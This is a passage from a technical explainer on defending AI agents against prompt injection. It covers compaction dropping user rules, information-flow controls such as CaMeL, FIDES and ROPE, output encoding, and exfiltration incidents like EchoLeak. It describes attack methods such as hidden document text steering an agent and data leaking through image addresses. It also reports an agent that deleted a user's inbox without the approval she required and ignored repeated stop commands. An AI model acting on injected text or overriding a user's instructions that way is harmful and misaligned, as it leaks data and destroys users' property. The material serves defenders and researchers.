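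Deleting notes after a fixed period limits how long a false one can do harm, but the buyer then has to repeat preferences that haven't changed. Age is a poor guide to whether a note is still correct. In a test the review cites, memory systems that only added notes did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while systems that revoked contradicted notes stayed accurate. Revoking would remove last year's bracket price as soon as the new one arrived, but an expiry date is still useful for removing an attacker's note that nothing contradicts.

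### Summaries of long histories

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, many agents use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary written by a model. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instruction from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The model is told to record progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps for another model that will take over.

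Whether a constraint survives summarisation depends on what the summarising model treats as important at that moment. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a mistake from the shortened context alone. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, on one set of tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set.

Ordinary performance tests can miss this loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very large context limits. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore finish its task and still break the user's rules.

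#### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on her computer to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to Fortune (2026), the agent deleted the entire inbox, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Yue had tried the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. In her account, which Willison quotes, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. A screenshot shows her telling the agent three times to stop while it continued working through old messages. Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored her new instructions.

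*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a very similar failure in a test. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent to wait for approval, which it did at first. The summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional email. When the user later asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten messages.

No attacker was involved in either case, but one could exploit the same weakness. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between compaction deleting a rule and the gradual fading that Gamage measured, where the rule is still in the context. It also studies attacks that bias the summary so that a legitimate rule disappears. An attacker could then use the white paragraph to try to make the summary omit the rule against writing to unknown addresses, instead of using it to order an email.

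#### Injections that survive the summary

A summary can also carry an injection forward. If the white paragraph has led the assistant to think it should collect rival quotes, the summary may list this as the next step, with no white text or other sign of its source. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether injections survive in this way under the summary prompts that several products use.

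The position of the summary can make the problem worse. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, software returns the summary to the context as a new user message. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy might then treat an instruction from a PDF as if it came from the buyer. Marking the summary as untrusted would avoid this, but the model might then also disregard the buyer's own instructions in it.

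Developers can avoid this choice by having software copy the buyer's instructions into a list separate from the summary and restore them unchanged after every compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this kind of extraction preserved most constraints. The extraction should read only the system prompt and the buyer's own messages, because otherwise an injected rule could become permanent. Approvals need the same care. One of the prompts in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) has a separate heading for approvals, where the model must record what it requested and the exact answer it received.

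A developer can also shorten the history without rewriting it, by using software to replace the contents of old tool results with short placeholders. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, agents solved as many problems with this method as with summarising, and it cost less. The method suits the purchasing assistant because it removes the supplier's text and leaves the buyer's words unchanged. If the assistant needs the offer again, it can reopen the file, but that brings the white paragraph back into the context.

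## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training, filtering and context reduction make it less likely that an injection will mislead the model. Other defences are designed on the assumption that one eventually will, and are meant to prevent a misled model from doing serious harm on its own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a strict version of this principle, in which once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

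No model can guarantee this, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such software to a reference monitor, an idea from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor checks every action against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. These requirements help locate weaknesses. For example, a policy written by a language model is hard to verify.

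### A dangerous combination of abilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The purchasing assistant has all three, and removing its email tool might not be enough, because links and images can also carry data out. Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws by closing the outgoing route, but cannot do so when users combine tools from different sources themselves.

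Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. Changing something includes deleting files or placing an order, so the rule covers more than theft.

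A developer could apply the rule to the purchasing assistant in three ways:

| What the developer restricts | How the assistant works | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads only documents from trusted colleagues | It cannot read the supplier's offer |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It reads the offer but no internal files | It cannot compare the offer with the contract |
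| Actions and communication | It saves a draft, which the buyer checks and sends | The buyer has to review every message |

Only the last option suits the renewal offer. The white paragraph might still make the assistant look up rival quotes, but the quotes would leave the company only if the buyer sent them.

An agent's abilities can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because an injection from the web may still be in the context when the agent reads private data.

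The rule is easy to apply but coarse. A single contract and an entire mailbox both count as private data, although leaking the mailbox would be far worse. Meta also says the rule does not prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and software allows only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add another call or change the address, but it can change any of the email's content.

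For the renewal offer, the plan would be to open the offer, open the contract and save a draft. The software would block the search for rival quotes because it is not in the plan.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates planning from reading untrusted text. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads that text. A quarantined model reads it but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes data between them.

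Suppose the assistant has to reply to an address given in a document. The quarantined model finds the address, and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model issues a command to email `$VAR` without seeing the address, and the orchestrator fills it in when it sends the email. No text from the document can reach the privileged model. But if the document gives an attacker's address, the orchestrator will still send the email there unless something checks where the address came from.

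### CaMeL: checking the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds this check. A trusted model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. A conventional software interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to email the total from Norbury Steel's latest offer to priya@company.example, but the supplier's email contains a sentence meant to redirect the message to an outside address. A simplified run goes as follows.

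1. The trusted model reads only the buyer's request and writes this program:

```
offer = find_latest_email("Norbury Steel")
total = reader("What is the total price?", offer)
send_email("priya@company.example", total)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line. It labels the email as coming from the supplier and records who may read it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns a total. The planted sentence may mislead this model, but the model cannot send anything, and its answer can only go into `total`.
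4. The interpreter labels `total` as derived from the supplier's email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks that the recipient came from the buyer and that Priya may read the offer. Both are true, so the email goes to Priya.

The outside address never becomes the recipient, because the program takes the recipient from the buyer's request. If the buyer instead asks the assistant to write to whichever contact the offer names, the program has to take the recipient from the supplier's email. The interpreter detects this from the label and either refuses the call or asks the buyer to confirm the address.

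Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They found no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

The drop in completed tasks can be much larger. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a set of 60 shopping, coding and daily-life tasks in which agents often have to change their plans, and CaMeL completed none of them. The models were different from those in the AgentDojo test, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap between the two results.

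CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Its developers showed that information could leak through side channels, which reveal data without passing it directly to a tool. For instance, an attacker might learn something from whether the program stops with an error.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that attaches two labels to all data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label in each case:

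trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the buyer and the finance team may read both Norbury Steel's contract and a rival's quote, while Norbury and the rival may each read only their own document. Only the buyer and the finance team may then read a letter that draws on both.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules that use these labels. One allows an action with consequences only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. A message that satisfies either rule can go out, so the buyer can send a document to someone new as long as no untrusted text has entered the context. But once the assistant has read a supplier's offer, the software would block the combined letter to Norbury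 or the rival.

FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables, like the dual-model pattern, but the planning model may open a variable if necessary. Doing so makes the planning model's context untrusted, and the software then restricts what the model can do next. The planning model can also leave the variable closed and have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, where the program stays the same whatever the tools return.

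With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the text was not enough to prevent them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, a rough indication of how much the extra complexity reduces performance.

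### ROPE and SPILLWAY: checking destinations without a fixed plan

ROPE, from a team that overlaps with AutoDojo's, lets the user's request decide which sources the agent may rely on.

1. Once for each system, developers list every tool that can change something and every detail that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each detail gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
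2. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and adjusts the rules. It never sees tool results. If the buyer says to use the address in Priya's email, for example, the model adds Priya as an accepted source.
3. While the agent works, software records who wrote each piece of text. It relies on evidence such as a verified sender, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
4. Before a tool changes anything, software checks that each protected value appears in full in an accepted source. This can be the request, an authenticated source the user named, or the user's own records.

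The final check doesn't use a language model, so rewording an injection cannot make a forbidden address acceptable. The agent can still change its plan as it receives new information.

On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini without a defence completed 46.7% of its tasks when no attack was present, and 49.6% of fixed attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of its tasks and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, the next best of the defences with low attack success rates, it completed 18.3% of its tasks.

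These results depend on having a capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, adjust the rules. With three cheaper models in that role, the agent completed 20% to 23.3% of its tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. When the team let the cheaper models tighten the default rules but never loosen them, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell to 15% to 18.3%.

SPILLWAY, from Lim and colleagues, normally accepts a destination only if the user named it or a tool returned it in a typed field. It does not use a model to set rules for each task, though fixed rules and a language model can allow some of the calls it initially refuses.

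Across three models and four groups of AgentDojo tasks, agents with SPILLWAY completed an average of 52.2% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% without a defence. No standard attack redirected an action to an attacker, compared with 30.5% of attacks on undefended agents. SPILLWAY also removes suspicious text before the model reads it, and its rules recognise the template of that standard attack, which could have made the destination check look more effective than it is. However, the attack success rate was also zero on the one model where the team tested the check without removing suspicious text.

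Lim and colleagues also reran ROPE on the same tasks. It completed 39.5% of them, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. But they used each agent's own model to adjust ROPE's rules, and ROPE's developers had already shown that weaker models do this badly. In a separate test with ROPE's intended model, the gap between ROPE and SPILLWAY was smaller, but SPILLWAY still completed more tasks under attack.

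### When attackers adapt

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from static tests. Narisetty and colleagues warn that many filters and trained models also did well in static tests before adaptive attacks broke them. They ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates during the task.

On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers' attack designed to mislead the model that updates the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the attack's instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

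This study is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. It has not been peer reviewed, and the team, which works for a security company that builds similar defences, tested only one handwritten attack on one weak model.

AutoDojo, the stronger attacker that Ma and colleagues used, succeeded against Progent more than 12% of the time on two of the three models they tested. On Qwen3-235B, it raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. It barely changed the attack success rate against ROPE.

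Progent and DRIFT both use language models to make some security decisions after untrusted text has arrived, so an attacker may be able to influence those decisions. ROPE's final check doesn't use a language model. The comparison supports keeping models out of the final decision where possible, but ROPE's own developers ran it. SPILLWAY has been tested less against adaptive attacks. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks from PISmith against it, and 0.6% succeeded, but nobody had optimised those attacks for SPILLWAY.

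### Checking tool calls with rules or classifiers

A company can add simpler checks to an agent without rebuilding it around CaMeL or FIDES. A rule might forbid the agent from writing files outside a project folder or connecting to an unapproved website. For the purchasing assistant, software could refuse any email address not in the supplier register. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they don't take into account whether an unusual action makes sense. For example, if a web service moves to a new address, a simple rule cannot distinguish the genuine replacement from an attacker's copy.

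A classifier, often another language model, can judge whether a proposed call serves the user's request. Xiang and colleagues argue that such judgements are sometimes necessary, but that the classifier should see only a structured description of the call or the change of plan. This gives an attacker less opportunity to mislead the classifier, because it never reads the original email.

SPILLWAY's judge can only restore calls that the rules have refused, and it must approve both the destination and the purpose of each one. But when the team turned off the step that removes suspicious text, the judge approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

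Companies already use automatic checks in place of some approvals. Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans for its coding tool, Claude Code. In this mode, Claude Code asks for permission less often.

### Narrow credentials and sandboxes

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions someone has authorised. If the purchasing assistant logs in with the buyer's full account, an injected instruction could make it do anything that account allows.

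The principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The assistant could have a separate account that can only read one supplier's folder and save drafts, and that expires when the task ends. The file store and mail server would then enforce these limits even if the software that checks tool calls had a fault.

The access a task requires is sometimes impossible to know in advance. Xiang and colleagues describe an assistant that has to invite a new colleague to Slack, a workplace chat service, and add her to the right channels. Her details are in a message the assistant has not yet read, so nobody can write the narrowest possible permission at the start.

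A sandbox isolates an agent from the rest of the computer or network. Meta suggests running a research assistant's browser in one, without the user's logged-in sessions, so that a hijacked assistant cannot use those accounts. A sandbox does not stop the agent from misusing actions it is allowed to take. If the purchasing assistant is allowed to email suppliers, it can still send one of them the wrong document.

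### Human approval

Approval works best when software holds an action until a person responds. A mail program that required confirmation before deleting messages would have protected Summer Yue's inbox even after her agent lost the instruction to wait.

Frequent requests make human approval less reliable. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns that users may blindly confirm warnings. These sources are not giving measured error rates, so a company cannot use their warnings to estimate how many bad actions its staff would miss.

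The number of approval requests is easier to measure. Kolluri and colleagues argue that software with FIDES-style labels needs to ask for approval only when it cannot establish that an action follows the rules. On AgentDojo, basic labelling reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own system, Prudentia, shows the agent the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, and required up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. The team ran these tests without attacks and assumed that people would approve every necessary action, so the results do not show whether people would make better decisions.

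Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten tool calls. This saves time but makes a mistake more harmful. A buyer who approved the supplier's PDF without seeing the white paragraph would also mark that paragraph as trusted.

An approval screen should show all the text the model will receive, including anything invisible in the original. For a payment, it could show the proposed account number beside the one in the company's records, because comparing two numbers is easier than answering a general question about whether to continue.

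### What strict controls block and what they miss

The usual objection is that these controls make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that strict systems can complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks, but they call the comparison unfair because the protected agent gets no human help, while the unprotected one may do anything without permission. In practice, a careful company would require approval for many of the unprotected agent's actions. This is a good answer for such a company, but it does not help one that needs an agent to run overnight without staff.

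Someone also has to write the policies, and a reasonable policy can be too strict for one task and too lenient for another. Xiang and colleagues show this with CaMeL's rule for payments, which requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because only the bill names the recipient. If the user asks it to repay Joe for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online. A prompt injection on the web page could inflate the amount, and the rule would allow the payment because the user named Joe as the recipient.

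ROPE reduces this work by letting developers reuse one table of rules across many tasks, but the rules don't protect against any harmful detail missing from the table. Similarly, Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate actions.

Fixed plans work poorly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. When a coding agent has to fix failing tests, for example, the right changes depend on the errors it finds. Developers can add alternative branches to a plan, but they cannot foresee every error, and an attacker may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. Xiang and colleagues propose letting agents revise their plans, with a tightly restricted model reviewing each change. They accept that this gives up a complete guarantee, and aim to stop easy attacks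 and make the rest harder.

ROPE allows new plans but still blocks some legitimate tasks. In one test, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The correct account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have put a false one, so ROPE refused the payment. In tests without attacks, ROPE refused a tool call in 96 of the failed tasks, and 83 of those refusals were for this reason. The agent could make such payments safely if the company already had the correct account number on file, or if a person confirmed it through another channel.

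False information can also cause harm without changing where an action goes. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent recommended a hotel that the injection promoted, which required no tool call. In another 21, it sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive detail come from a source that an attacker could edit.

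Ma and colleagues reply that a more specific request can avoid the last problem, but that no check on tool calls can stop a misleading answer. The purchasing assistant has the same weakness. If a supplier's offer misstates the current contract price, the assistant may follow the buyer's plan exactly and still save a draft based on the wrong figure. Someone or something has to compare the draft with the contract to find that error.

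## Making output safe for the program that receives it

Model output is untrusted text for any program that reads it, because an injection may have influenced any part of it. A mail program or browser has to display the purchasing assistant's draft before a buyer can compare it with the contract, and text that looks harmless to a reader can make such a program load an image or run a script. The output may also go to a database, a spreadsheet or a second model.

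The term "improper output handling" comes from a list of common risks by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for developers. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before other components receive it. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so passing the output on unchecked is like giving that person indirect access to the receiving program. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chatbot's reply goes straight to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

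### One string, three destinations

A character that means nothing special to one program may be part of a command in another. Suppose the assistant extracts this harmless part description from a supplier's offer:

`5" bracket <O'Brien & Sons>`

Software has to treat it differently depending on where it goes next.

| Destination | What the software sends |
|---|---|
| Web page (HTML) | `5&quot; bracket &lt;O&#39;Brien &amp; Sons&gt;` |
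| Database (SQL) | The command `SELECT price FROM parts WHERE description = ?`, with the original string as a separate value |
| Another program (JSON) | `"5\" bracket <O'Brien & Sons>"` |

In HTML, the language of web pages, angle brackets enclose tags, which control how the browser lays out the page or what it loads. If software inserts the description unchanged, the browser treats the supplier's name as a tag and displays only `5" bracket`. A real tag inserted this way could load an image or run a script. HTML encoding replaces each special character with a code, such as `&lt;` for `<`. The browser then displays the original character without acting on it.

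If software pastes the description into an SQL query between single quotes, the apostrophe ends the value after the letter O, and the database tries to read the rest as part of the command. A parameterised query avoids this, so the description needs no encoding.

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange named values. It puts text in double quotes, so an inch mark (") in a description would end the description early. Software therefore adds a backslash before the mark, and the receiving program removes the backslash.

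Encoding for the wrong destination causes new faults. If a developer applies HTML encoding before searching the database, the database looks for `O&#39;Brien` and finds nothing. If the developer puts the value from the SQL query on a web page without encoding it, the supplier's name disappears again. Software should therefore keep the original string and encode it for each destination only when sending it there.

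Software that passes model output to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, should pass it as a separate argument and not as part of the command. A spreadsheet may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so software should store the output as text. If the output supplies a file name, software should check that the file is inside the intended folder.

These methods protect a value inside a command that the developer has written, but they don't help if the model writes the whole command. In an example from OWASP, a user asks a chat tool to delete every table in a database, and the model produces a valid query that does so. The developer could instead let the model choose from a few prepared queries, or give it a read-only database account.

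No equivalent encoding exists for output that goes to another language model, so the developer has to treat that output like a supplier's email.

### What a schema guarantees

A JSON schema describes the form that a piece of JSON must have. The company could require this form for each price the assistant extracts:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "item": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 60 },
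    "price": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
    "currency": { "enum": ["EUR", "GBP"] }
  },
  "required": ["item", "price", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The following output passes:

```
{
  "item": "5\" bracket <O'Brien & Sons>",
  "price": 4,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

Software would reject a price of "about four euros", a missing currency, or an extra field containing a bank account. But the accepted description still contains angle brackets, so it needs HTML encoding before it appears on a web page.

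Software can also enforce a schema while the model is writing, a method called constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, which training alone cannot do. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, includes constrained decoding among its recommended defences.

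A schema guarantees the form of the output but not its truth or intent, so a price of 40 passes even if the offer lists 4. If the schema allows only "accept" or "reject", an injection can still change which one the model chooses. An invented software package name can also have the right form. OWASP warns that models sometimes make up such names, and that developers who trust them may download malware.

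A strict schema can cause the model to output a false value. If the schema requires a price and the offer contains none, constrained decoding forces the model to supply one. The developer should allow an empty value for such cases.

### How links and images carry data out

When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full address to a server, which usually records it. An address can contain data as well as a location. If an injection makes the assistant put a rival's price in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the price when the browser tries to display the image. The buyer doesn't have to click anything and may notice only a broken picture.

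A link normally leaks data only if someone clicks it, but some chat apps automatically fetch a preview of every link in a message. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that a preview makes the same kind of network request as a click. An assistant that replies through such an app can therefore leak data as soon as its answer arrives.

The safest measure is to load nothing automatically. The app can leave out remote images and show links as plain text, but users then lose useful charts and pictures. Willison (2024) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice that developers can turn off link previews for assistants that post to Slack. Microsoft (2025) says it blocked data leaks through images after Rehberger reported one, and then blocked leaks through certain untrusted links.

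A developer who wants to keep some images and links can restrict them to a list of permitted domains. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared such a list with warnings in the prompt. They tested each defence 30 times on an agent that used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to summarise a web page containing an injection.

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
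| Delimiters around the page | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the agent still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every request. This was an easy test for the list because the attacker's domain was clearly not on it. The attack was also made easier because the private data was already in the context.

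A content security policy applies a similar list in the browser. A website sends the policy with each page, listing the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, so it can block an image that the app's own filter missed.

A policy that controls images does not stop a user from clicking a link, and it does not cover requests from the assistant's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email containing injected instructions could make the agent find private data in a user's inbox and send it out in a web address. The request came from the service rather than the user's computer, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have shown no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw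 in 2025.

### OpenAI's check on web addresses

A list of permitted domains works badly for an assistant that has to browse the whole web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons. Many trustworthy sites redirect visitors to other sites, so checking only the first domain is not enough. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through without reading them.

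OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public.

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web automatically, records public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically, software looks for the exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

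An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the purchasing assistant put a rival's price into a new address, the index would almost certainly not contain that address. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the user the information about to be sent, which gives the user something specific to judge.

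The check does not make browsing fully safe, since a public page may still contain an injection. The agent can also leak some data through its choice of which public address to open. One choice among *N* addresses conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 addresses. That is far too little to transmit a price list but enough to reveal whether the company has accepted a bid.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses this remaining leak and suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. The blog's author had reported the image problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first check that December. He later found ways around the check and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. He calls the newer design a significant improvement, but warns that some of OpenAI's developers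 may not know they need to use it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. They called the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May and published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. The prompt injection in the email then made Copilot put sensitive details into an image address in its answer, and the employee's app loaded the image automatically. The attack could expose emails and files that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf.

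Reddy and Gujral identify three layers that should have stopped it.

| Layer | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Detect injections in incoming text | The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient |
| Link removal | Remove external links from Copilot's answer | The filter recognised one way of writing a link but missed an equivalent one |
| Content security policy | Prevent the browser from loading images from unapproved domains | An approved Microsoft service could fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf |

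Microsoft's record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. This is close to OWASP's definition of improper output handling. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because they disagreed on whether the harm extended beyond Copilot.

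The link filter failed because it searched for a known form of unwanted text, while the program that displayed the answer accepted other forms. A safer design first converts the answer into the form the browser receives, then removes every link and image that isn't on a permitted list. The filter can then catch an unwanted link however the model wrote it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, though using them may make Copilot miss relevant emails. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack, so parts of their account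 of Copilot's internal filters are inference.

About a year later, researchers at Varonis found a similar flaw in Copilot's Enterprise Search and called it SearchLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that Microsoft's software neutralised HTML tags only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it could send an image request before the tags were neutralised. The content security policy didn't stop the leak because it permitted Bing, which could fetch an outside address itself. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too and found no evidence of malicious use. An app that displays answers as they arrive has to make each piece safe before the browser receives it.

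### Where fixed rules stop

Microsoft calls defences such as classifiers probabilistic, because they make attacks less likely but don't stop all of them. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, because they offer "hard guarantees" against particular attacks. An HTML encoder replaces `<` with `&lt;` whatever the surrounding sentence means, so rewording the sentence doesn't help an attacker. Developers can also test an encoder on every special character, but no test of a classifier can cover every possible sentence.

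But a content security policy doesn't stop data from leaving through a domain it allows, as happened in both Copilot flaws. Before approving a domain, a developer should check whether it redirects visitors, fetches outside addresses or hosts strangers' files. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can take over legitimate sites, so a domain that was safe when approved may not stay safe.

A rule also has to cover every way output can reach a screen. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that the desktop version of Anthropic's coding tool displayed some large HTML files without its usual content security policy. A malicious file could then run a script to steal a developer's passwords and keys. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports another preview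 flaw, since fixed, that let chat data leak from ChatGPT even in Lockdown Mode.

Even a rule that covers every route does not check meaning. Suppose the assistant's summary of the renewal offer includes the sentence "Please send future payments to our new bank account." The sentence contains no special characters or links, and it satisfies any schema that requires text. Every program can handle it safely, but the buyer may still send money to a thief. To catch it, a filter has to interpret the sentence and compare it with what the company knows about the supplier.

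## How output filters judge a response in its context

Whether a filter should allow a response often depends on who will receive it and why. A hospital pharmacist needs the correct dose of a strong painkiller, but a chatbot for teenagers may have to withhold it. A workplace assistant can show a colleague's salary to the payroll manager but not to the person at the next desk. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw help the engineers who have to repair it, but they also help an attacker trying to break into a company that still runs the software.

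The same problem arises if the purchasing assistant drafts the sentence "Another supplier has offered us €3.80 per bracket." This is useful in a note to the finance team, but in a letter to Norbury Steel it gives away a rival's quote. A filter that receives only the sentence has to allow it in both documents or block it in both.

### What the filter receives

Developers can give a contextual output filter several things besides the response, and each helps it detect a different kind of problem.

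| Added information | What the filter can detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Content the user did not ask for | The buyer asked for a price comparison, but the answer includes a payment instruction |
| The earlier conversation | A breach spread over several messages | One message renames a rival "Company X", and a later answer lists Company X's prices |
| The sources | A claim the sources do not support | The draft gives a price of €40, but the offer lists €4 |
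| The user's and recipient's rights | Information someone may not have | A letter to Norbury contains a rival's quote |
| A written policy | A breach of the organisation's own rules | The draft promises an order that no manager has approved |

Information about access rights has to come from the company's own records, because anyone can type "I am the payroll manager" into a chat, and an injection could contain the same sentence. The staff directory and the file store already record who may read what. Software can pass those records to the filter, or it can compare the recipients with the permitted readers itself, as FIDES does.

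If a filter is built on a language model, giving it the sources also exposes it to any prompt injection they contain. Developers can give the filter extracted values instead of whole documents, as they can with the classifiers that check tool calls, but it then has less to check the answer against.

### Writing the policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy have four parts: an instruction that fixes the form of the verdict, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. A policy on rival quotes could look like this:

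```
INSTRUCTION
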